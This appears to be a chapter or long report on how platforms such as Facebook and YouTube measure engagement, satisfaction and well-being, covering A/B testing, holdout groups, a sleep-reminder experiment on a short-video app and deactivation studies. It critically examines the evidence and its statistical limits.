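YouTube's measure started closer to ordinary engagement. The site had been trying to increase views. Around 2011 Cristos Goodrow, who became its vice president of engineering, sent its leaders an email with the subject "Watch time, and only watch time." Stray quotes Goodrow's argument that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. Defining happiness this way means assuming that people's choices reveal what is good for them.

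In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and began to count viewing time. Watch time was probably a better proxy than clicks, because a misleading title alone could no longer make a video successful. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube reported that clicks fell at first but retention (people's continued use of the service) improved in the long run.

YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day. To reach it, engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and in 2016 they found around 150 of them. If each added 0.2%, the total gain would be about 35%. Each change was too small for a viewer to notice, so reviewers who looked at them separately would have had little reason to ask how the extra viewing affected people.

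YouTube made some exceptions. It stopped recommending "trashy, tabloid-style" videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" with a picture of a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time was down by half a percent. After three months, it had recovered and risen above its earlier level. Goodrow said this was because people had found more satisfying things to watch. He was describing his own company's success, but the delay matters for anyone running such tests, because the change would have looked like a mistake after three weeks.

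### Predicting survey answers for everyone

By 2015 YouTube had begun to measure satisfaction as well. Google later explained that people who watched for longer were not necessarily having a positive experience. The site began surveying some viewers about particular videos. One version of the survey offered five answers, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Most of the answers were superlatives because people tend to give fours and fives on ordinary five-point scales, which makes it hard to distinguish a decent video from an excellent one.

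Only a tiny fraction of views produces a survey answer. To use the answers in ranking, a platform goes through several steps:

1. It shows the survey after a random sample of views and records the answers.
2. It combines each answer with data about the video, the viewer and what the viewer did.
3. It trains a model to predict the answer from those data.
4. It uses the model to predict how every user would answer about each candidate video, including users who have never seen a survey.
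5. It adds the prediction to the weighted sum, alongside predicted clicks and viewing time.

The predictions are weak for any one person. A platform that Cunningham and colleagues don't name reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explained about 4% of the variation. It can still help choose among thousands of items. If scores follow a bell curve, the 10% of items with the highest predictions would be about 0.35 standard deviations more satisfying than average. But a model that works for cat videos may do worse on politics. Partnership on AI warns that frequent surveys tire people out, and they answer fewer as a result. It suggests paying a panel of users to answer regularly, which would also show how their opinions change over time.

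Satisfaction in this sense is still quite different from well-being. In a 2019 paper, YouTube's engineers counted likes, along with ratings of recommendations, as satisfaction objectives, although a like is also a standard form of engagement. By 2023 YouTube was also surveying users about their experience of the homepage that day, with possible complaints such as too many "clickbait" videos or too few new topics. These surveys cover more than a single video but still measure users' opinions of the product.

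YouTube has published little about what the surveys achieved. Stray found no figures for how much satisfaction had risen and no results on life satisfaction or social connection. The company had said that satisfaction was part of a "responsibility" metric but hadn't explained the metric's purpose. Its public statements up to 2020 didn't mention well-being, so it promised less than Facebook did.

### What practitioners have learned about mixing signals

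Other platforms' experience suggests which parts of these two histories are typical. Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked at LinkedIn or Pinterest, report on a workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven major platforms. Much of the evidence was private, so outsiders cannot check some of the findings.

The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. In a long-running Twitter comparison, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But participants thought platforms could keep more people by adding quality signals, which are scores that are the same for every viewer, such as how likely a post is to be spam. Many had found that quality and engagement conflict, particularly for political and health content.

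In one test, Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing the signals that had held back clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the largest effects. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most metrics, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years it was less active. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, so a company that relies on these tests could easily discard signals that would help it keep users.

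Another useful signal is engagement from people who usually disagree. In 2020, Facebook staff found that comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be more helpful and respectful than those that appealed to one side.

Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about single items. Several reported that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, although others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Companies can also choose how to word the questions. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. The company could then use a harmless-sounding question to justify a more controversial decision to demote certain posts.

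These findings give platforms a business reason to use quality signals and surveys, but retention is only another proxy for benefit, since habit and social pressure also bring people back. When platforms measure broader outcomes, such as well-being or polarization, ranking changes typically move them by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. One participant advised that "a narrow scope works". Reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, is possible, but raising general well-being is much harder. Facebook had chosen the harder goal and used a measure that couldn't show whether well-being was improving.

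### Who chose the measures and who could check them

| | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the measure | Executives and product staff | Executives and engineers |
| What users contributed | Answers about meaningful content and interactions | Ratings of videos and recommendations |
| What the company published | The aim, a general description and a fall in time spent | The aim, a technical description and some effects on viewing |
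| Whether it measured well-being | Yes, in 2018, but it did not publish the result | No published result by 2020 |

Users answered questions but had no known say in what to measure, and staff could choose weights for reasons unrelated to users. In July 2020, while deciding whether "angry" should count for zero or half a point, staff asked the communications department which figure would be more "externally defendable", a question about the company's reputation. Zero may well have been the right choice.

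Outsiders could not have corrected either measure at the time because they had neither the weights nor the test results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms publish their ranking weights and the metrics they use to judge product teams. It also wants every platform to keep a holdout group that receives no design changes for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. This rule would have made Facebook's 2018 comparison public years earlier. It would help outsiders judge well-being only if platforms also had to ask users inside and outside the holdout group about it. Otherwise, a company could report only visits and viewing time.

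Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since gone back to presenting increases in time spent as good news. In 2018 Zuckerberg had offered a 5% fall in time spent as proof that Facebook wanted people's time to be well spent, and said the company didn't normally share such figures because they were not the best way to understand engagement. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had "improved quality so much" that time spent on Facebook rose by 5%. That increase could mean that people enjoyed the videos more or that they found them harder to stop watching. By mid-2026, more than two billion people were using Facebook every day (Meta, 2026).

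## Experiments that platforms run on themselves

A/B tests give platforms their best evidence of what a ranking change causes, but only for the outcomes they measure. Users are randomly assigned to the old or new version, so if the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference.

### How a test decides what ships

Suppose a team tests a new ranking weight on a million randomly chosen users and compares them with a million others. After two weeks, the first group has averaged 60.3 minutes of viewing a day and the second 60.0. If viewing time has a standard deviation of 50 minutes, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.14 minutes. The team can be fairly confident that the new weight increased viewing by between 0.16 and 0.44 minutes a day. It then checks a few other metrics, such as content quality, and proposes a launch.

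Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Tests typically last between three days and three months. Even 10,000 a year is 27 a day, so senior managers can look closely at only a few. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, 10,000 tests of changes that had no effect would still produce about 250 apparent improvements.

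Companies often launch a successful change gradually. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a new method of summarizing shoppers' past behaviour for a recommender system. Over four weeks, the company raised the share of traffic using the method from 1% to 100%, then withheld it from 5% of traffic for another ten months. Sales were 1.37% higher with the method than without it.

### What a short test of engagement can miss

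A platform could judge its tests by their effect on well-being if it surveyed users in both groups. But ranking changes usually have small effects on well-being, which take many survey answers to detect. A test needs about 15.7/d² answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations.

| Effect on well-being | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
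| 0.01 SD | 157,000 |
| 0.001 SD | 15.7 million |

Platforms get clicks from every user but survey answers from only a few. A 2020 Facebook document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues described measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Narrower questions can work better. For example, Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

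Most tests therefore rely on engagement, and most are short. The short duration is less of a problem for measuring engagement than one might expect. When Netflix re-examined 200 A/B tests, two-week results led to the same launch decision as two-month results in 95% of cases. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe mostly agreed that effects seldom change direction.

The size of an effect can change considerably over time, however. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed, their time on the platform was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows along a simple curve, only about 15% of it would be visible after one week.

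Effects reverse more often when a change affects the quality of what people see, as with YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. Similarly, when Facebook tried sending people only the most relevant notifications, use fell at first, so a two-week test would have favoured sending more. After a year, however, use was higher than in the comparison group. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reports that satisfaction rose too.

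This evidence about timing mostly concerns use and revenue, so it doesn't show how long a test of well-being should last. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short tests also over-represent heavy users and can leave out people who don't open the app during the test.

### When one group's version affects the other

A simple comparison assumes that each user's outcome depends only on the version that user receives. On a social platform, it also depends on what other people see and post. Suppose a new ranking lowers each user's well-being by 1 point through their own feed, and by another 3 once everyone else has it, because it makes them post more angrily. A test on 1% of users would show a loss of about 1 point, while launching the ranking to everyone would cause a loss of 4.

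Interference can also come from shared training data. A recommender system usually learns from all its users, including both groups in a test. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, examine what happens when a new version shows more new videos than the old one. Its users' responses reveal which of those videos are good. The old version learns from the same records and starts recommending the good ones too, without having to show anyone the bad ones. It then performs better in the test than it would alone.

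In simulations of four simple algorithms, this bias exaggerated the rate at which users accepted recommendations by nearly ten times in the worst cases. The researchers also analysed a real test in which a large recommender system promoted recent content in a quarter of countries. Among the other countries, engagement with recent content was higher where people's tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries. Leakage would produce this pattern, but similar countries may also have changed in similar ways for other reasons.

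Engineers can train each version only on its own group's data, but then both versions have less to learn from, which may hurt the one with the smaller group more. Complete separation is also often infeasible, according to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025). Assigning whole countries or clusters of similar users keeps more of the useful data together but makes the experiment's estimates less precise. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes weighting the training data differently for each version. Brennan and colleagues point out that this requires estimates of how likely each version was to recommend each item, which can be hard to obtain.

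### Holdout groups

Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often set product teams' goals over six to twelve months and measure progress against a holdout group that doesn't get the new features. Holdouts can reveal slow effects and measure the combined effect of many changes. In 2018, Facebook found through a six-month holdout that its new ranking had not improved well-being.

During a long-running test, engineers must keep the old version working and some users miss out on real improvements, so platforms tend to reserve such tests for their most important changes. Platforms also tend to end ordinary tests early when the effects are very large, so the tests that run for a long time are not representative. Teams may also keep revising the new version during a test. After a year, the difference between the groups reflects all the revisions, and it is hard to tell which one mattered.

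Holdouts don't remove interference either. In the example of the angrier posts, people in the holdout group also lose the 3 points that come from everyone else's behaviour, so the comparison still shows a loss of 1. The 12-month holdouts that the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends would have this limitation. If a platform started a new holdout every year, each would compare the current platform only with the previous year's version.

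Both methods compare one version of a platform with another. To learn whether people would be better off without the platform, researchers need a deactivation experiment, which Meta has tried internally.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

A recommender system can also learn from a test in ways that outlast it. Luo and colleagues believe this happened when the Chinese short-video platform they studied tried to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, in which they told viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted these clips to a random 10% of its registered users by changing their scores:

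new score = S + b × D

Here S is the clip's ordinary score and b is a fixed boost, whose size the platform did not reveal to the researchers. D is 1 if the user was in the treatment group, the time was between 1 and 5 a.m., and the user had not yet received a reminder, and 0 otherwise. The boost made a clip more likely to reach the feed but did not guarantee it, and each user received at most one boosted clip.

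The researchers sampled 200,000 people who had been active on the first day, half from each group. In the treatment group, 18.48% received at least one reminder, compared with 2.26% of the control group, who could still get one through the ordinary ranking.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and overall use was 2.18% higher. Part of the increase lasted long after the boost ended. The paper's weekly estimates, which differ slightly from these daily ones, are:

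| Period | Late-night use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear difference |

Luo and colleagues explain the result as follows:

1. Before the campaign, the system underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. It showed them few and so learned little about that interest.
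2. The boost made the system show them one anyway, which the researchers call forced exploration.
3. Some users responded well, and their responses entered the training data.
4. The system updated its estimates and began to recommend more celebrity videos and related material.
5. The new feed suited these users better, so they used the app more, even after the boost had ended.

Their mathematical model explains why ordinary use would not have corrected the mistake. The system estimates a user's interest as m, while the true level is θ. New evidence moves the estimate by ω(θ − m), where ω is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is more informative. Because updates use resources, the system changes the feed only if the move exceeds a threshold. Suppose true interest is 0.9, the estimate is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. Routine evidence with an ω of 0.1 would move the estimate by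 0.04, too little to change the feed. If the user's response to a clip raised ω to 0.5, the estimate would move by 0.2 and the feed would change.

### Could one clip do this?

The 14.75% increase is an average for the whole treatment group, most of whom never received a reminder. If the reminder clips caused the entire increase, it came from the additional 16.2% of users who received one because of the boost. Those users' use would then have risen by an average of about 91% of the control group's average use (14.75% / 0.162).

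The paper uses the random assignment as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of receiving a clip. The estimates are 92.85% for late-night use and 13.51% for overall use. The latter is about 15 minutes a day for someone who spends the platform's typical 1.8 hours a day on the app.

The late-night figure looks more extreme than it is because the average includes the people, about a third of the sample, who did not use the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the experiment. Compared with the average for everyone else, the increase is about 60%. That is still a very large effect for one short clip among some 3,200 recommendations over eight days.

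The feeds changed as Luo and colleagues' account predicts. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most, and the pattern lasted for eight weeks. But the changes were small. Celebrity videos rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06%, a relative increase of 1.46%. Even if the whole change came from people newly shown a clip, they would have received less than one extra celebrity video a day in a feed of 400. For games, which gained the most, they would have received about four extra videos. It's hard to see how this could increase someone's late-night use by 60%, unless the system also became much better at choosing videos within each category. Luo and colleagues suggest that it did, but they infer this from viewing patterns and did not observe the retraining.

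The extra late-night use could also have caused the increase in game recommendations, rather than the other way around. If the clips kept people on the app for some other reason, the system would have collected more evidence about what they like at night and might have recommended more games as a result. The timing is also consistent with this, since the effect on late-night use was largest in the campaign week and halved the week after, which could mean a passing reaction to the clips plus a smaller, lasting change in the feed.

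If the retraining account is right, the effect should be largest among the users the system had most to learn about. Luo and colleagues expected these to be people who had been receiving a moderate amount of celebrity content. This group's recommendations did shift the most towards celebrities, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

Luo and colleagues considered several other explanations. Novelty or persuasion should have faded quickly and would not explain the changes across categories. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, people should have become especially likely to watch celebrity-related videos when the system recommended them. Instead, people watched a larger share of recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. The campaign also had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which the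 boosted ranking does not control, so a general increase in attachment to the app is less likely. The researchers conclude that advertising alone probably can't explain the results, though they don't rule it out.

They also checked whether the boost affected people it should not have reached. Among people who never opened the app at night during the experiment, use was the same in both groups. Among those who had not used it at night in the week before the experiment, late-night use was slightly lower in the treatment group. That difference could easily be chance, but the reminders may have worked as intended for a few people.

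Interference is harder to check, because the same system made recommendations for both groups and learned from both. Luo and colleagues expect this leakage to have been small. Only 10% of users were in the treatment group, the boost changed very little of what they saw, the platform updates its models in batches, and each person's feed depends mainly on their own history. Any leakage should have made the control group more like the treatment group, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't measure the leakage.

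A further experiment could test whether retraining caused the rise in late-night use by showing a clip to two random groups and keeping one group's responses out of the training data. If late-night use rose equally in both, retraining would not be the cause. A third group could receive a celebrity clip that didn't mention sleep. For now, the original experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but much weaker evidence about why.

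The A/B test also doesn't show that the campaign harmed anyone, because nobody measured well-being. People who spent longer on the app at 2 a.m. may have slept less, or they may have been awake anyway and switched from another app. Luo and colleagues leave this question open. Still, the test found an effect that human review would almost certainly have missed, since a rater watching a kind message about bedtime would have no reason to object.

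### How small changes add up

Platforms usually test changes separately, but users experience all of them together. Suppose a platform launches 400 changes over several years, each of which slightly increased engagement in its test. Unknown to anyone, 250 of them each lower well-being by 0.001 standard deviations, and the other 150 each raise it by the same amount. If the effects add up, well-being falls by 0.1 standard deviations.

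Nobody reviewing a single change could realistically have noticed the harm, because detecting an effect of 0.001 SD takes 15.7 million survey answers per group. Detecting the combined effect would take only about 1,600 per group. A holdout group that received none of the 400 changes could therefore reveal a harm that 400 separate tests had missed, except for any part of the harm that also spread to the holdout group.

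A platform could adopt more harmful changes than helpful ones even if no one at the company wanted that. A team may try equal numbers of changes that make a feed more useful and changes that make it harder to put down. If the second kind raises viewing time more reliably, more of them will pass the test. YouTube's search for around 150 tiny gains in watch time shows that a company can select changes this way, but it doesn't show that viewers were worse off.

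Real effects may overlap or cancel out rather than add up, so a platform can't calculate the total from separate tests. The workshop's finding that effects rarely change direction is reassuring, but it doesn't cover the combined effect of many changes, which Sigerson and colleagues set aside. Someone has to be responsible for measuring that combined effect, because a product team that answers only for its own launches has little reason to do so.

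### Feedback loops and the timing of measurement

Even without new launches, a feed keeps changing because the recommender system and its users influence each other. Researchers outside the platforms can rarely follow this for years, so some simulate it. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They simulated two years of further choices with eight recommendation algorithms, retraining them every month.

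Simulated users accepted a fixed share of recommendations, between none and all of them. Otherwise, they chose from a mix of popular items, their own past favourites and unfamiliar items. The researchers measured how evenly each user's consumption was spread across the items they chose.

At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations often consumed more varied content, especially on Last.fm. But when the researchers followed the same users from month to month, variety fell at every level of reliance. In an invented example, variety scores out of 100 might fall from 70 to 50 for people who rely heavily on recommendations and from 60 to 40 for those who rely on them lightly. Comparing only the final scores would favour recommendations by 10 points, even though both groups had lost 20.

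Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in variety illusory, which seems too strong because the gap between the groups is an estimate of the effect of relying on recommendations. The decline occurred at every level of reliance, apparently including zero, so recommendations can't be its only cause. It may come partly from the simulated users' tendency to return to popular and familiar items. Variety is also not the same as well-being, since someone who plays the same three albums all year may be happy.

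The simulation is more useful as a warning about when to measure. In the simulation, purchases on Amazon became concentrated on fewer items, quickly at first and then more slowly. A test that began in the second year would have missed most of this shift and could have suggested that the system was harmless. To avoid this mistake, a platform needs to measure outcomes before it changes its system and at several points afterwards, for users with the change and users without it.

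## Experiments that pay people to stop using a platform

Deactivation experiments pay a random group of users to leave a platform for a time, to find out whether they are better off without it. Researchers don't need access to the platform's code or ranking weights, so universities have been able to run these experiments independently. Meta's internal attempt, Project Mercury, became public through lawsuits in the United States.

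A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers recruit users, often through advertisements on the platform, and survey them about their well-being.
2. They ask how much money each user would want for deactivating their account for, say, four weeks.
3. From the users whose price is low enough, they choose a group at random and pay its members to leave.
4. At the end, they survey everyone again and compare the two groups.

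### The effects of leaving Facebook or Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that paid Facebook users to stay off the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. They reported higher well-being and became less politically polarized, but knew less about the news. After the payments ended, they kept using Facebook less than the comparison group.

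*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that some of the same researchers ran with Meta's help before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the three answers into an index. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

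Some people took the offer and then logged back in. During the five weeks when only one group was being paid to stay away, 15% to 20% of that group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers corrected for this much as Luo and colleagues did in the sleep-reminder study. The offer had removed 87.1% of Facebook use, so they divided the difference between the groups, about 0.052 SD, by 0.871 to get 0.060 SD.

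The last column of the table shows where each effect would move someone who started exactly in the middle, at the 50th percentile.

| Experiment | Participants compared | Time away | Improvement (SD) | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | 4 weeks | 0.09 | 53.6 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | 6 weeks, against 1 | 0.060 | 52.4 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | 6 weeks, against 1 | 0.041 | 51.6 |

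These improvements are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the 2020 result is equivalent to about one person in 26 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (SD). Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. Facebook's average of 0.06 SD could also mean that 6% of users gained a full SD and the rest gained nothing.

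Instagram's effect was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, which would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the age and gender groups could be due to chance, although the result fits public concern about Instagram and young women. The overall Instagram result is also uncertain because the study measured 61 main outcomes, most of them political, and some could have changed by chance. After correction for this, the Facebook effect remained statistically significant, but the Instagram effect did not.

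A subset of participants let the researchers track their app use. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only nine fewer minutes on all apps combined, and those who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. The benefits therefore come mostly from replacing one app with others, and the study provides little evidence about what would happen if people spent that time offline.

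Allcott and colleagues also checked whether they could have reached the same results without randomization, by comparing heavy and light users or following the same people over time. These methods gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes made a harmful platform look helpful. Hundreds of published studies use such methods, and these errors are a good reason to give even a small effect from an experiment more weight than a large correlation.

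### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Meta-analyses of the dozens of smaller experiments have produced quite different results. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (June 2026) combined 35 studies with 7,160 participants and found that restricting social media reduced depressive symptoms by 0.22 SD and improved well-being by 0.36 SD. The effect on depressive symptoms would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, where a higher percentile means fewer symptoms. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

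These reviews cover different experiments and outcomes. The 2025 review included only complete breaks, while the 2026 review also included limits on use. Depressive symptoms and life satisfaction need not change together, since someone may sleep better for two weeks without feeling differently about their job or marriage.

A more serious difficulty is that most experiments are small. By the formula used for A/B tests, detecting an effect of 0.06 SD takes about 4,400 answers in each group. The studies in the 2026 review averaged about 205 participants. With 140 people in two equal groups, a difference must reach roughly 0.33 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, any significant result from such a study must exaggerate it more than fivefold. A review will then overestimate the effect if journals mostly publish significant results.

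Results from small experiments vary widely. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials of a complete break lasting at least a week, with estimates ranging from 0.02 SD among 151 people to 0.47 SD among 140. The precision-weighted average was 0.11 SD. The 2020 results are probably the best guide for American adults who leave one platform. However, some of the smaller trials restricted social media in general, and giving up several apps at once may do more good than giving up one.

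Other trials show little effect because participants hardly change their behavior. In *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, Dolan (2026) reports on four experiments by Bradley, Howard and colleagues with more than 870 young adults. The researchers asked some of them to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Mental health did not improve, but most people exceeded their limits, even with daily reminders. In the first three experiments, participants had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media and cut back by only 12 to 29 minutes. These results are good evidence that asking people to use social media less doesn't help much, but they can't show what would have happened if people had kept to their limits.

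### Expectations and volunteers

Participants in these experiments know whether they have left Facebook, whereas a patient in a drug trial may not know whether they took the drug or a placebo. Someone who believes that social media is bad for them may report feeling better after a break because they expected to. The effects are so small that a few such people would be enough to produce the whole result.

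The 2020 experiment reduced this risk by having the control group leave for a week, so that both groups saw themselves as part of a deactivation study. Most of the survey was also about politics, which made it less obvious that the researchers were interested in mood. But the people who left for six weeks still knew they had been away that long, and Allcott and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that this influenced the answers. That group also earned $125 more, which may have improved some people's mood. The lasting drop in Facebook use after the 2018 experiment is harder to attribute to expectations about a survey, although it could reflect a broken habit rather than greater happiness.

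Volunteers may also differ from other users. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million people, and about one in 530 of them (19,857) ended up in the main sample. Most of the others never clicked on the invitation, as is normal with online surveys. Those who clicked could take part only if they would leave Facebook for $25 a week. This excluded people who value Facebook highly and may have the most to lose by leaving, such as a carer whose only support group meets there. It may also have excluded people who can't bear to stop. The researchers weighted the sample to match ordinary users on characteristics such as education, political party and time spent on the platform, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. All participants were adults, so the results don't cover the teenagers at the centre of many political debates.

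### How long people need to stay away

A few weeks may be too short to measure the benefits of leaving a platform. In the first days, people may feel bored or irritable, as smokers do when they quit. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* makes this argument against a 2024 meta-analysis by Ferguson, which combined 27 studies and found no effect distinguishable from zero. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed the same studies, accounting for the length of the break, and concluded that breaks help.

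Later reviews also disagree about whether longer breaks help more. In the June 2026 meta-analysis, longer restrictions had larger effects on depressive symptoms. But in the 2025 review of complete breaks, four weeks away did no more good than one, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. Neither comparison is randomized, so other differences between the trials may affect the results. For example, researchers who run longer trials may also recruit different people or enforce the rules more strictly. An experiment that randomly assigned people to breaks of one, four or twelve weeks would be better evidence.

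Withdrawal probably had little effect on the 2020 results, since the final survey asked about the previous four weeks, which began at least two weeks after participants quit. But six weeks is probably too short to show slower effects. Someone who quits for that long is unlikely to rebuild a neglected friendship or recover from years of poor sleep, and a person who relies on Facebook for news of distant relatives may not miss it until much later.

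### Leaving alone and leaving together

People in these experiments leave a platform while their friends stay, which can be worse for them than leaving together. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that they might receive a randomly chosen offer and that their earlier answers would determine whether they accepted it. A student who would accept $40 but asks for $60 can't raise the offer by doing so, and would miss out on an offer of $50.

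The students first priced leaving alone, then leaving when all other participants at their university had also received an offer to leave. Finally, they priced an arrangement in which every participant at the university, including themselves, would deactivate. The researchers said they would carry out this mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students. The average answers from current users were:

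| Arrangement for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Leave when others also have an offer | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Students wanted money to leave TikTok by themselves, yet on average they would have paid for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Their model takes a campus without TikTok as its starting point, with a value of zero. The average user's position with TikTok is then worth −$24. The price of leaving alone is the difference between using TikTok and being left out, so being left out must be worth:

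−24 − 55 = −$79

Using TikTok is therefore the better of two bad options. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$6 for using it and −$53 for being left out. Researchers who had asked only the first question would have reported that TikTok was worth $55 a month to its users.

The students differed a good deal around these averages. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave the platform, while many others would have wanted compensation. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that many non-users would also have paid, including 83% of those not on TikTok. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, where fear of being left out is seldom a reason for use. Only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without those apps, so the students did not simply dislike technology.

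When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, which fits the idea of a trap less well than the 60% who would have paid for a joint break. Some may have wanted a month off together without wanting to lose TikTok for good. For Instagram, more users preferred a world without it (57%) than would have paid for a joint break. The sample is also selective, since only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students thought there was about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen, but those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

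These prices measure what students want, which may differ from what would improve their mental health. They do suggest that ordinary deactivation experiments could underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving, because people who leave alone also suffer from being left out. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning whole schools or colleges and measuring students' well-being, though they would have to persuade most of the students to take part.

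### Habit and self-control

People can also stay on a platform because they have trouble stopping. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults that measured two features of addiction. One is habit formation, in which use today leads to more use later. Participants paid to cut back on social media for three weeks still used it less after the payments ended.

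The second feature is a lack of self-control, which here means planning to use something less and then failing to do so. The researchers gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits on each app. Using it was optional and unpaid. A person with perfect self-control would not need such a tool, but 89% used it, and the group's app use fell and stayed lower. Participants were also willing to pay to keep the tool. These limits may have worked better than the ones in Bradley and Howard's experiments because people chose their own limits and had software to help keep them.

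The researchers combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of participants' use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over an hour for 32%. The overall estimate depends on the model's assumptions and covers web browsers as well as social apps, so it doesn't mean that a third of time on Instagram is unwanted. But it roughly measures the conflict between impulses and plans that Kleinberg and colleagues described in theory. It also partly supports defenders of people's choices, because by this estimate more than two-thirds of use was not due to poor self-control.

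Participants who cut back reported less mindless scrolling and less lost sleep, and their overall well-being improved modestly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that regulators could require default time limits that users can change or turn off. They also point out that addictive features are hard to distinguish from ones that people simply enjoy.

### Separating the feed from the service

Deactivating Facebook removes the ranked feed along with friends' photos, groups, advertisements and notifications, so if people then feel better, any of these could be the reason. Suppose a deactivation experiment finds that using Facebook lowers well-being by 0.06 SD. That result can't show whether ranking helps or harms users, because the experiment doesn't test Facebook with a chronological feed. If that version would lower well-being by 0.10 SD, ranking reduces the harm, but if it would not lower well-being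 at all, ranking causes the entire loss.

Facebook's early history suggests that a social network can do harm without a ranked feed. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, whom Allcott and colleagues cite, studied Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before the site had a news feed. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook has changed so much since then that this finding can't show how much harm, if any, ranking now adds.

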